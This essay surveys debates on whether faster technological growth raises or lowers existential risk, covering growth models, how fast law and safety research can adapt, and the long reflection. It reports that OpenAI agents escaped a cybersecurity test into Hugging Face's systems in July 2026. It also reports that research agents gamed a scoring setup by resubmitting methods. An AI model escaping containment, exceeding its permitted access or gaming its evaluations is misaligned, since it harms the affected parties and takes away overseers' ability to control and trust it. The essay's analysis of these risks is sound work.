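| Natural dangers, upper limit | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 870,000 years |
| riceissa, if growth stopped now | 0.3% to 4% | 0.003% to 0.04% | 2,500 to 33,000 years |
| Trammell's illustration for today | 1% | 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| Stern's figure | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| Ord's estimates for the next century | 19% | 0.2% | 500 years |

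Apart from the limit on natural dangers, these figures are guesses or assumptions. But all the figures for human-made risk imply that a civilisation that stayed at its present level of technology would be very unlikely to last even a million years. Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, concludes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". This is a fair summary of what the model implies about stopping forever, but it is less helpful for judging a temporary slowdown, which prolongs exposure to the present hazard rate for only a limited time and might make later steps safer.

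Suppose humanity could pause for a century before facing dangers that now carry a 19% risk, all of it from new steps. A pause that itself carried a 1% risk would be worthwhile if it reduced the later risk to below about 18.2%. If the pause carried a 9.5% risk, as Stern's figure implies, the later risk would have to fall to below about 10.5%, a reduction of almost half (own arithmetic). The case for a long pause could therefore be strong or weak depending on the risk of waiting, which people disagree about by a factor of ten or more.

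The hazard rate could also change during a pause. Another commenter, Alex HT, suggested that people who imagine a safe world without growth may be assuming that safety work would continue, for example on clean energy or on relations between the United States and China. If it did, the hazard could keep falling while the rest of the economy stopped growing. But riceissa said that stopping would be more worrying just after somebody had invented a dangerous technology that didn't contribute to growth. A society that stopped then would face the danger without the defences that might have followed.

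The commenters also questioned how long the benefits of growth take to arrive. Aschenbrenner's graphs cover hundreds of years, and faster growth appears to raise the risk of extinction during the first hundred. If powerful AI arrives within decades and either destroys humanity or makes it safe, the later period when wealth is spent on safety may come too late to matter. Alex HT accepted this, but noted that different parameters, such as a much higher growth rate, could compress the whole curve into decades.

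### Would rivals spend their wealth on safety?

The researcher Carl Shulman made the most influential criticism of Aschenbrenner's draft. The planner in the model chooses what is best for the whole world, and Shulman thought this assumed away nearly all of the problem. Such a planner would have no nuclear arsenals and would not detonate nuclear bombs in war. After the SARS outbreak, it would have paid for enough research, surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19 at the start.

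Real governments behave differently because most of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes to other people. Even the largest country contains only a small fraction of humanity, politicians worry about their next election, and each voter has almost no influence. Countries also build dangerous weapons because they fear that only their rivals will have them. Shulman argued that wealth doesn't remove this fear, since a rich country has as much reason as a poor one to avoid being conquered. Countries could already have high consumption and very low risk if they solved these cooperation problems, but if they can't, getting richer may not reduce the risk much.

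One defender of the model agreed that the world spends too little on safety but thought impatience was a bigger cause than rivalry. If the United States cared about everyone in the world equally, it might be willing to pay about ten times as much to reduce existential risk. If it cared only about its own residents but valued future generations as much as the present one, it might be willing to pay many thousands of times as much. The defender also worried more about companies and regulators tolerating mistakes for profit than about arms races. The model already includes impatience, which this defender saw as the main problem, because its planner is impatient.

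Shulman answered that caring about the far future could make rivalry worse. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared that totalitarianism would otherwise last for a very long time. He added that the interests of people alive today are more than enough to justify spending a great deal on safety. A rational world government would delay a technology that it thought had a 1% chance of destroying society, and would spend enormous sums on testing, even if it cared nothing for later generations.

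Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies preventing catastrophes even without concern for the far future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite their work as evidence that present policy is far from the best even for an impatient planner, but reply that policy need not be perfect for faster growth to lower the total risk. If policy will eventually weigh consumption against safety in roughly the right way, growth makes this happen sooner, and slowing down lowers the total risk only if policy fails badly enough and for long enough to outweigh this benefit.

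How severe a policy failure would have to be to keep the hazard rising depends on the kind of failure. If governments always let people keep twice the share of consumption that the planner would, the hazard would be four times as high as in the simulation but would still fall over time. Reducing that share too slowly would be much worse. The hazard falls only if the share shrinks by more than 1% a year, and the planner in the simulation shrinks it by 1.2%, so a modest lag in policy would be enough to keep the hazard rising (own arithmetic).

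If richer countries also spent more on weapons, α would be higher and policy would have to tighten even faster. Rivalry therefore mainly weakens the claim that growth will lead people to spend on safety. It is less of a problem for the simpler claim that a given range of dangerous technology levels does less harm if humanity moves through it quickly, which doesn't depend on how the planner behaves. But speed helps only if the hazard eventually falls for some other reason, such as better defensive technology, and if rivals don't handle each level more carelessly when they hurry.

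Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against using their model to oppose regulation. One of the main ways growth makes the simulated world safer is by bringing strict regulation sooner. They mention the investor Marc Andreessen, whose attacks on AI regulation could be read as saying that humanity should give up hardly any consumption for safety. They say their paper gives no reason to believe this.

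### Why Ord reaches a different verdict

Ord argues that humanity could lose a year by advancing progress if humanity's end also comes a year sooner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, an acceleration can lower the risk and never raises it, at least when the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The two arguments are compatible because they make different assumptions about the danger and measure different things.

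Ord assumes a catastrophe that happens when humanity reaches a particular level of technology. Reaching that level sooner brings the catastrophe forward without making it more likely, as with transition risk at ζ = 1. But if the catastrophe happens, people will have had fewer years of life before it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask only whether the catastrophe ever happens, so they do not count those lost years.

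Their model contains a similar case. If γ is below 1, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress, but acceleration can bring it sooner. Humanity might have lasted a very long time at a low level of technology with a tiny hazard rate, but instead it quickly reaches a level where the rate stays high. This shortens the expected length of human history.

Which effect matters more depends on how much state risk there is and how long humanity could last. Suppose humanity will face a single step with a 10% chance of disaster, and doubling the speed of progress would bring that step forward from 100 years away to 50. If there is no other danger, the chance of survival is 90% at either speed. In the 10% of cases where the step goes wrong, humanity ends 50 years sooner at the faster speed, an expected loss of five years. If the step goes well, humanity reaches whatever lies beyond it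 50 years sooner.

If humanity also faces a hazard rate of 0.1% a year until it reaches the step, its chance of surviving both dangers is about 81% at the present speed and 86% at double speed. In a future that could last a billion years, the difference of about four percentage points is worth some 40 million years, far more than the five lost years (own arithmetic). Ord does not dispute this part of the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit him, and Bostrom before him, with noting informally that passing quickly through a dangerous period can make survival more likely.

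Only an acceleration gives this benefit. If humanity got one year ahead and then continued at its usual speed, it would skip one year of the present danger but spend as long as before at every later level. If the present danger is 0.1% a year, skipping that year would raise humanity's chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a billion-year future, that would still add hundreds of thousands of expected years (own arithmetic), if the danger eventually passes. If it never passes, the chance of lasting survival is zero at any speed, and the remaining effect is Ord's lost year.

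Benjamin Todd raised a related problem in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft. Even if humanity is certain to die out eventually, it might last tens of millions of years first, and a policy that extended that time would be extremely valuable. Aschenbrenner replied that futures in which humanity survives a very long time are so much more valuable that they should dominate the calculation, but he agreed that the intermediate cases needed more thought. Someone who thinks those cases are likely would need to know how the speed of progress affects how long humanity survives, as well as its chance of never dying out.

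## Can safety research and institutions keep up with faster change?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the planner tightens safety policy as technology advances, which is one reason faster growth lowers risk. But protection may depend more on how much time has passed than on the level of technology. A parliament, for example, may need two years to pass a law however fast laboratories work. If danger grows with technology but protection improves only with time, faster progress widens the gap between them.

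Technology can speed up while people think, learn and negotiate at their usual pace. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. If everything in history had happened ten times as fast, including human thought, the same events would have followed in the same order. Speeding up only technology has the same effect as slowing people down. They compare a tenfold acceleration to a century in which inventions arrived on their actual dates but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

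### When protection follows the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the problem with a simple example. The hazard rate is:

δ = A × x

As before, A is the level of technology, but x is now the share of its danger that remains after safety measures. The measures improve with time alone, and technology grows at a pace that depends on a number k:

x = (1 + t)^−2

A = (1 + t)^k

Cumulative risk is then:

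X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt

If k is below 1, the total, X, is 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5, X is 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of lasting survival. With k = 1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero. These values of k are only examples, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the result for any rise in k from below 1 to above 1. The table shows how the chance of survival changes over time (own arithmetic).

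| Time elapsed | No progress (k = 0) | Slow progress (k = 0.5) | Fast progress (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 61% | 56% | 44% |
| 10 units | 40% | 25% | 1% |
| 100 units | 37% | 17% | about 1 in 70 million |
| Forever | 37% | 14% | 0% |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If it were a thousand years, the hazard rate would start at Stern's figure of 0.1% a year. Unlike in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, humanity does best in this model if technology stops advancing altogether, because protection keeps improving anyway.

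The conclusion reverses if protection improves with technology rather than with time. If x = A^−2, the hazard rate is 1/A. Slow progress (k = 0.5) then makes catastrophe certain, while fast progress (k = 1.5) gives humanity the 14% chance of survival (own arithmetic).

Real protection probably depends on both technology and time. Suppose x = A^−a × (1 + t)^−b, where a measures how much protection comes with technology and b how much comes with time. Faster progress lowers the hazard rate at every date if a is above 1 and raises it if a is below 1 (own arithmetic). Speed therefore helps if a 1% advance in technology brings more than a 1% improvement in protection. Nobody has measured a for the world as a whole, but we can look at which kinds of protection advance with technology and which take time.

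### What takes time and what people can hurry

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times faster. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course. This is one participant's recollection, but it is plausible.

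Some delays are procedural. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they have to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government can shorten a notice period, but not the time a slow side effect takes to appear.

Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent advisers would speed this up dramatically. Officials also need time to learn enough to judge the advice they receive. Trust builds slowly too. A country that wants to see whether its rival will keep an agreement for ten years has to wait ten years, although better inspection tools could replace some of the waiting.

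Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect the worst mismatches where defence requires more physical work than attack. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both finding and repairing weaknesses, so defenders may keep pace. They may not keep pace with engineered diseases, because a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each person.

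Suppose designing a vaccine takes three months, and producing and distributing it takes another nine. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the whole process still takes more than nine months, only about 1.3 times as fast as before. An attacker whose work is almost all design would become nearly ten times as fast (own arithmetic). Building spare factories in advance would help defenders more than speeding up design further.

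### Research that has to be done in sequence

Some research is also hard to speed up because its steps must be done in order. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued for this reason that slower growth might be good news. Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, thought that "friendly AI" (FAI), meaning AI that would reliably act in humanity's interest, would require a deep theory in which each insight depended on earlier ones. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to assemble from pieces that many teams could develop at the same time, and likely to benefit more from computing power. A richer world would pay for more work on both, but the extra money would speed up unfriendly AI more.

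For example, suppose the theory requires ten insights, each of which takes three years and builds on the one before, so it takes 30 years however many people work on it. Suppose dangerous AI requires 20,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide freely. With 500 researchers, dangerous AI takes 40 years, and the theory is ready ten years before it. Doubling the number of researchers to 1,000 shortens the time to dangerous AI to 20 years, so the theory comes ten years too late (own arithmetic).

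The reply *Economic growth and parallelization of work* accepts Yudkowsky's picture of research but argues that growth gives people more time to think. If the population stays about the same, growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. For example, a researcher with a self-driving car can work on the way to the office, and so can follow a line of thought further before retiring and leaving a successor to start again.

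Growth probably doesn't help safety researchers enough. A researcher who works nine hours a day instead of eight would finish the 30-year theory in a little under 27 years, which would still be too late if dangerous AI arrived in 20 years (own arithmetic). Growth would have to make people think much faster, and until recently no technology came close to doing that.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised other doubts. One thought that institutions such as peer review already help people divide up work that looks sequential. Another pointed out that chip research had plenty of money and safety research had very little, so extra funding might help safety research more. Others worried that a stagnant society would be more bitter and less willing to listen to cautious people. One critic listed the claims the argument depended on and put the chance that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky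 answered that almost any event looks improbable if you break one route to it into many steps and leave out the other routes.

He didn't recommend deliberately slowing the economy, which he expected to have little effect and to carry its own risks. His argument is also weaker now than in 2013, when there were no powerful models to study. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and many people can run those at once. The argument would still apply to any safety problem that experiments can't settle.

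### Learning before adopting

Going slowly may also let people find out whether a technology is dangerous before they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast an economy should adopt an existing technology that raises growth but might be disastrous. They do not address how soon to invent such a technology.

In their numerical example, society initially believes there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without it lowers the estimated chance, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40 (own arithmetic from their formula). If the disaster does happen, half of the sectors using the new technology will be unable to go back to the old one. It therefore makes sense for the sectors with the least potential for harm to adopt first, while the rest wait for more evidence.

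In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. The better technology should be adopted more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage it can do grows with its abilities. Faster growth also shifts more of the value into the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it, while irreversible damage continues to grow. This resembles Bostrom's reasoning about cosmic delay, even though Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year.

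The result holds only where a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt more. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because other people bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely and making high-risk ones wait.

They also assume that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. They argue that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread, but acknowledge that early use might teach more. This assumption matters a lot. If learning were proportional to use and only 5% of the economy used the technology, waiting would teach society very little, since 20 years of experience would lower the estimated chance of disaster from 20% to just 19% (own arithmetic).

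### How far behind is the law?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. An earlier set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period, and the doubling time since 2019 is about seven months. Two later estimates are about four months, one from the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which used an 80% success rate, and one from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

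Legislation can take years to apply. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. Days before that date, an amending law postponed them to December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also gives August 2028 as the date for a second group of duties, which covers AI in products such as medical devices. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during the 16-month postponement of the first group (own arithmetic).

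| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (data since 2019) | 2.3 | 5 times |
| 4 months (later readings) | 4 | 16 times |
| 89 days (data since 2024) | 5.5 | 44 times |

The gap is large on any of these estimates, but the comparison is rough. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that AI does much worse when people judge the result as a whole. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models have already reached that level. An AI that can complete longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. The postponed legal duties mostly address harms such as unfair hiring, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

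The postponement is also evidence that legislators can act quickly. It went from proposal to law in about eight months, partly because the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. The original Act took more than three years. Law is therefore slow partly because of disagreement and lack of preparation, which people can reduce.

Developers have strong reasons to watch their own systems and can do so without waiting for a law, but they can fall behind too. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues cite the incident as an example of how AI could get past the barriers meant to contain it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found out only on 20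 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. One incident doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that a developer can be slow to discover what its agents have done.

### Can AI help safety research keep up?

The gap could grow much faster if AI took over the work of developing better AI. Chan and colleagues discuss the returns to research effort, r. When r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research capacity to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress keeps accelerating. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In the two years it might then take to pass a law,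 AI would advance as much as it would in 20 years at today's pace (own arithmetic).

Other bottlenecks might well slow progress, since researchers need computing power for their experiments and training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed. They also point out that AI could speed up safety research, and there is now some evidence that it can.

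Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The study covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery and being tricked by users into helping with something harmful. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each trial used one chip for about half an hour, and the agents had up to 48 hours in total. Chen and colleagues barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and rejected any method that noticeably damaged the small model's general abilities.

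The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, including on a test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

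The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the result mainly as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

For the question of keeping pace, the researchers' most important test was whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only part of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the Opus model's score in simulated conversations to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. However, the score covers only the ten chosen failures. Two of the three authors also have ties to Anthropic, which has an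 interest in the answer.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating, but the agents didn't do much to avoid detection, and a more capable system might do more.

The agents succeeded because they could measure each failure quickly. Five agents working in parallel tried 150 methods in about 30 rounds, which took about 15 hours of training. If a failure showed up only after the model had worked for a week, the same search would take about 30 weeks (own arithmetic). Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear this slowly, and warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than ability. Agents also cannot fix a failure that nobody has thought to test for. In the earlier formula, a could be above 1 for failures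 that are easy to measure and below 1 for those that are rare, slow to appear or hidden.

### Does danger have to come first?

People may adapt mainly because they can see a danger coming, in which case an early delay would teach them little. Suppose 100 people work on the safety of a technology today, and 1,600 will by the time it is about to become dangerous. If their number depends on how far the technology has advanced, a year's delay now adds 100 researcher-years of safety work, and a year's delay at the end adds 1,600 (own arithmetic). The later researchers could also study the dangerous system, or something close to it. This is a good argument for saving a slowdown for later, but it doesn't apply to work that has to be done in sequence, where an early year is worth as much as a late one.

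The economist Gans finds that rules that apply after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. This fits the view that people learn by using a technology and seeing what goes wrong. But someone must survive to learn, and liability cannot compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe. Learning from accidents is safe only if small ones come before large ones. The Hugging Face attack was a warning of this kind, but the first release of an engineered virus might itself be a global disaster.

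Biologists in the 1970s restricted a new kind of experiment without waiting for an accident. In 1973, researchers in California showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of their colleagues feared that this technique, known as recombinant DNA, might produce bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions based on each experiment's estimated risk.

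In June 1976, about two years after Berg's letter, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. Scientists had used the time to rank experiments by risk and to develop weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The feared harms didn't appear, and the agency began to relax the rules within three years.

So people can learn from a delay before any disaster happens, if they use it for specific work. But the biologists already had the technique, and they would probably have learned much less from a ten-year delay in discovering it than they did in those two years. They were also a small community that relied heavily on public money, and there were no products on the market yet. The danger turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, so Asilomar is evidence that scientists can organise precautions in time, but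 not that the precautions prevented a catastrophe.

Governments face the same problem of timing. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology often advances too quickly for the law. A government that acts early may know too little to write good rules, and one that acts late may no longer be able to do much. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them when the evidence arrives. Slow work such as drafting, negotiating and training inspectors would then be finished before speed mattered. Chan and colleagues also want AI companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, so that somebody notices the evidence.

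MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some preparation can wait. There is little point in people searching for new drugs themselves if AI will soon do it far better. But an agreement to share power may be possible only early on. The United States and China could each promise that, if it develops superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While neither knows which will get there first, both may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to agree.

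## Would humanity use extra time well?

Safety research and law need time for fairly definite purposes. Some philosophers want humanity to take far more time for a less definite one, which is to work out what the long future should be for. Ord proposes this in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes the book at length, gives his strategy in three phases:

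1. reaching existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low
2. the long reflection, in which humanity deliberates about its values
3. achieving humanity's potential, for example by settling other galaxies

MacAskill, who had been discussing the idea since 2018, also defends it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

### What people would decide, and what they would give up

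The central question would be what is ultimately valuable, and people who agree on all the facts can give opposite answers. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favour of the idea, contrasts two theories about populations. On the total view, every life with more happiness than suffering makes the world better. On the critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold, and worse if it is below. If the threshold is 2, adding a trillion minds with a welfare of 1 each raises the world's value by one trillion on the total view and lowers it by one trillion on the critical-level view (own arithmetic). Other questions include how to divide up space, whether to create digital minds and how far people should redesign their own minds.

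MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. Ord suggests a less austere model, the Renaissance, which lasted centuries and involved many fields while ordinary life went on. Before each irreversible step, he would require only enough confidence about the broad direction, not a complete answer.

Until then, nobody could send settlers to the stars or hand control to an AI whose goals people could no longer change. MacAskill would go further, judging by the passages in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical forum post. He wants many different cultures and fairly free migration, so that people can show which societies they prefer by moving to them. He also wants rules to stop any one culture from dominating others, possibly including limits on a country's population. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by politicians.

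### The price of waiting

Proposed lengths for the reflection range from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years, as quoted by Hanson (2021) in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*. Each year of waiting loses about three parts in ten billion of the reachable resources, so deliberation would have to improve the eventual outcome by about the same proportion to make up for it. The last column of the table gives the highest hazard rate that would keep the risk of catastrophe during the wait to 1% (own arithmetic).

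| Length of reflection | Resources lost, and improvement needed | Hazard rate that adds up to a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 0.000009% | 1 in 30,000 a year |
| 10,000 years | 0.0003% | 1 in a million a year |
| 1 million years | 0.03% | 1 in 100 million a year |

Taking 10,000 years to think would lose so few resources that it would be worthwhile if it gave humanity one extra chance in 300,000 of achieving a very good future instead of a worthless one. The risk of not surviving that long is much larger. Natural dangers alone, at the upper limit of one in 870,000 a year, would add up to a risk of about 1.1% over 10,000 years, nearly 4,000 times the loss of resources (own arithmetic). A civilisation with advanced technology could presumably deflect asteroids, but one that had spread to other stars would be safer still. At Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, hardly any civilisation would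 survive the 10,000 years, which is why Ord and MacAskill put safety first.

### The case for deliberating

MacAskill's main argument is that people have made terrible moral mistakes while confident they were right. Aristotle devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, people who set out for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and people today might take factory farming. Every earlier society that thought it had avoided serious moral error was wrong, so we should doubt our own confidence.

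Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book, is hopeful that time can bring moral progress. He sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance over the centuries, and notes that concern about the treatment of animals in industry is very recent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since any society that judges the past by its own values will see the changes that led to those values as progress. But enslaved people objected to slavery at the time, so its abolition was more than a change of taste.

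Mistakes matter more if nobody can correct them. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may soon set. Values could become locked in if one culture takes over the world or if someone builds an AI that enforces particular values indefinitely. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he adds that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should try to make the winning values open-minded and "morally exploratory".

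Delay therefore has option value, which is the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. Suppose humanity must pick one of two ways to settle space, one worth 100 and the other worth 10, and has a 60% chance of picking the better one today. If deliberation raised that chance to 90%, the expected value would rise from 64 to 91. An increase in the chance of about two in a million would make up for the resources lost in 10,000 years. But if the chance fell by one percentage point, the resulting loss would be more than 4,000 times the loss from those resources (own arithmetic). The value of delay therefore depends almost entirely on whether people would judge better or worse at the end of it.

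Option value is also worth little if the wrong people end up choosing. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they will probably avoid most of the terrible outcomes anyway. Most of the danger lies in futures where such people lose control, and leaving the hard questions for them to answer later doesn't reduce that danger.

### Who would enforce the wait?

Robin Hanson, the economist who also worked on the model of "grabby" civilisations, thinks the long reflection would require a world government. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of his post, reproduces the core of his argument, which is that irreversible change is normal. Millions of small choices about technology, work and family push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that nobody could practically undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would mean controlling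 much of ordinary life, whereas preventing a nuclear war means controlling a few exceptional dangers.

He then argues that the regime might never end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending it took a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever, and the reflection would cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent.

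Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that humanity couldn't complete the first phase, reaching safety, without making decisions that belong to the second, reflection. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. If people had to enhance their intelligence to deliberate well, or extend their lives to see the results, they would already have settled two of the biggest questions on the agenda. The forum reference page *Long reflection* concludes that safety and reflection may not make sense as separate stages, because people must trade one against the other throughout.

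Stocker also expects some groups to defect. The first to leave might claim a large part of the galaxy, and the more likely it seems that someone will break the agreement, the less reason anyone has to keep it. If a thousand groups each had a one-in-a-million chance of launching settlers in any year, the chance that none left would be 74% over 300 years but only about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years (own arithmetic). Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent defection.

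In a July 2026 conversation with Wiblin, Ord argued that moral norms offer another way, and that analysts underestimate them. A century ago, many intellectuals supported eugenics and would have expected people to use genetic engineering as soon as they could. Hardly anyone does, mainly because most people think it would be wrong, not because inspectors watch every laboratory.

A norm of this kind can survive a few violations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two babies. Other scientists condemned him, a court sent him to prison and few people followed his example. But one launch of self-copying machines could start the settlement of a galaxy, so a norm against leaving would need backing from something stronger, at least for the few projects capable of such a launch.

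Hanson's objection is strongest against a ban on all irreversible change. He concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Ord doesn't ask for much more than that, and expects life and progress to continue in most areas. They still disagree about which changes count as irreversible. One participant in the forum discussion suggested banning only changes that are impossible to reverse, not those that are very hard to reverse. The reply was that with enough effort people could undo almost anything except extinction.

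The danger of a permanent veto depends partly on the voting rules. Ord suggests requiring a large supermajority to close off options, as many constitutions do for amendments. That protects against a hasty launch, but it would also let a minority keep everyone at home. An expiry date would reverse the default, because those who wanted to keep waiting would have to win the vote. But everyone would also know the date in advance, and rivals might spend the last decades preparing to race.

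Whoever ran the reflection would have a lot of power during it. Officials who decided which changes were irreversible could apply that label to their opponents' plans. *Crooked Timber* argues that MacAskill pays too little attention to individual conscience, and that this is a kind of political obtuseness. A legal right to dissent would give some protection, but a government strong enough to stop every launch could probably take that right away.

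### Better values or just different ones?

Values can change without anyone having found a better reason. This is usually called value drift, and it is hard to distinguish from moral progress because people whose values have drifted generally approve of the result. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a long pause would make drift worse. War and trade harm people who misunderstand the world. A tribe that forgets how to hunt starves, and a firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt. In a safe society without growth, beliefs could instead spread because they were fun, flattering or useful for attacking other people. The post says universities are worse than businesses in this respect, and notes that Japan's long isolation produced no great intellectual advance.

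If the economy stopped growing, one person could get richer only at another's expense. People would then have a motive to invent moral arguments for why they deserved a larger share. MacAskill's ban on lying wouldn't help much, because scholars can go wrong without lying. They might avoid research that could get them into trouble, or repeat an analysis until it gives the expected answer.

The post also describes two problems with using migration as a test. A pleasant society without children could draw all its people from a slightly less pleasant one that raised them, even though the childless society couldn't exist on its own. If the most attractive country reached its population limit, it would have to turn people away, so migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

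The claim that competition corrects people's false beliefs is only partly convincing. Competition rewards true beliefs about hunting or engineering, but it can also reward cruelty, as slave-owning societies often prospered. On moral questions, the post argues more convincingly that practical work trains habits of careful thought, which people could keep up during a period of reflection as long as science and industry continued.

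A reader of the post worried that people might form different values if humanity had already dealt with every emergency. Many people devote themselves to a moral cause because something terrible is happening and they want to stop it. The reader didn't claim that the different values would be worse, but anyone designing a period of reflection would have to decide whether to welcome the change.

### Does deliberation improve judgement?

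Some evidence comes from experiments with ordinary citizens. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and moderated discussions, and then survey them again. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for making unauthorised immigrants return home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Voters in both parties moved away from positions their own side had favoured, so they were doing more than repeating their party's views.

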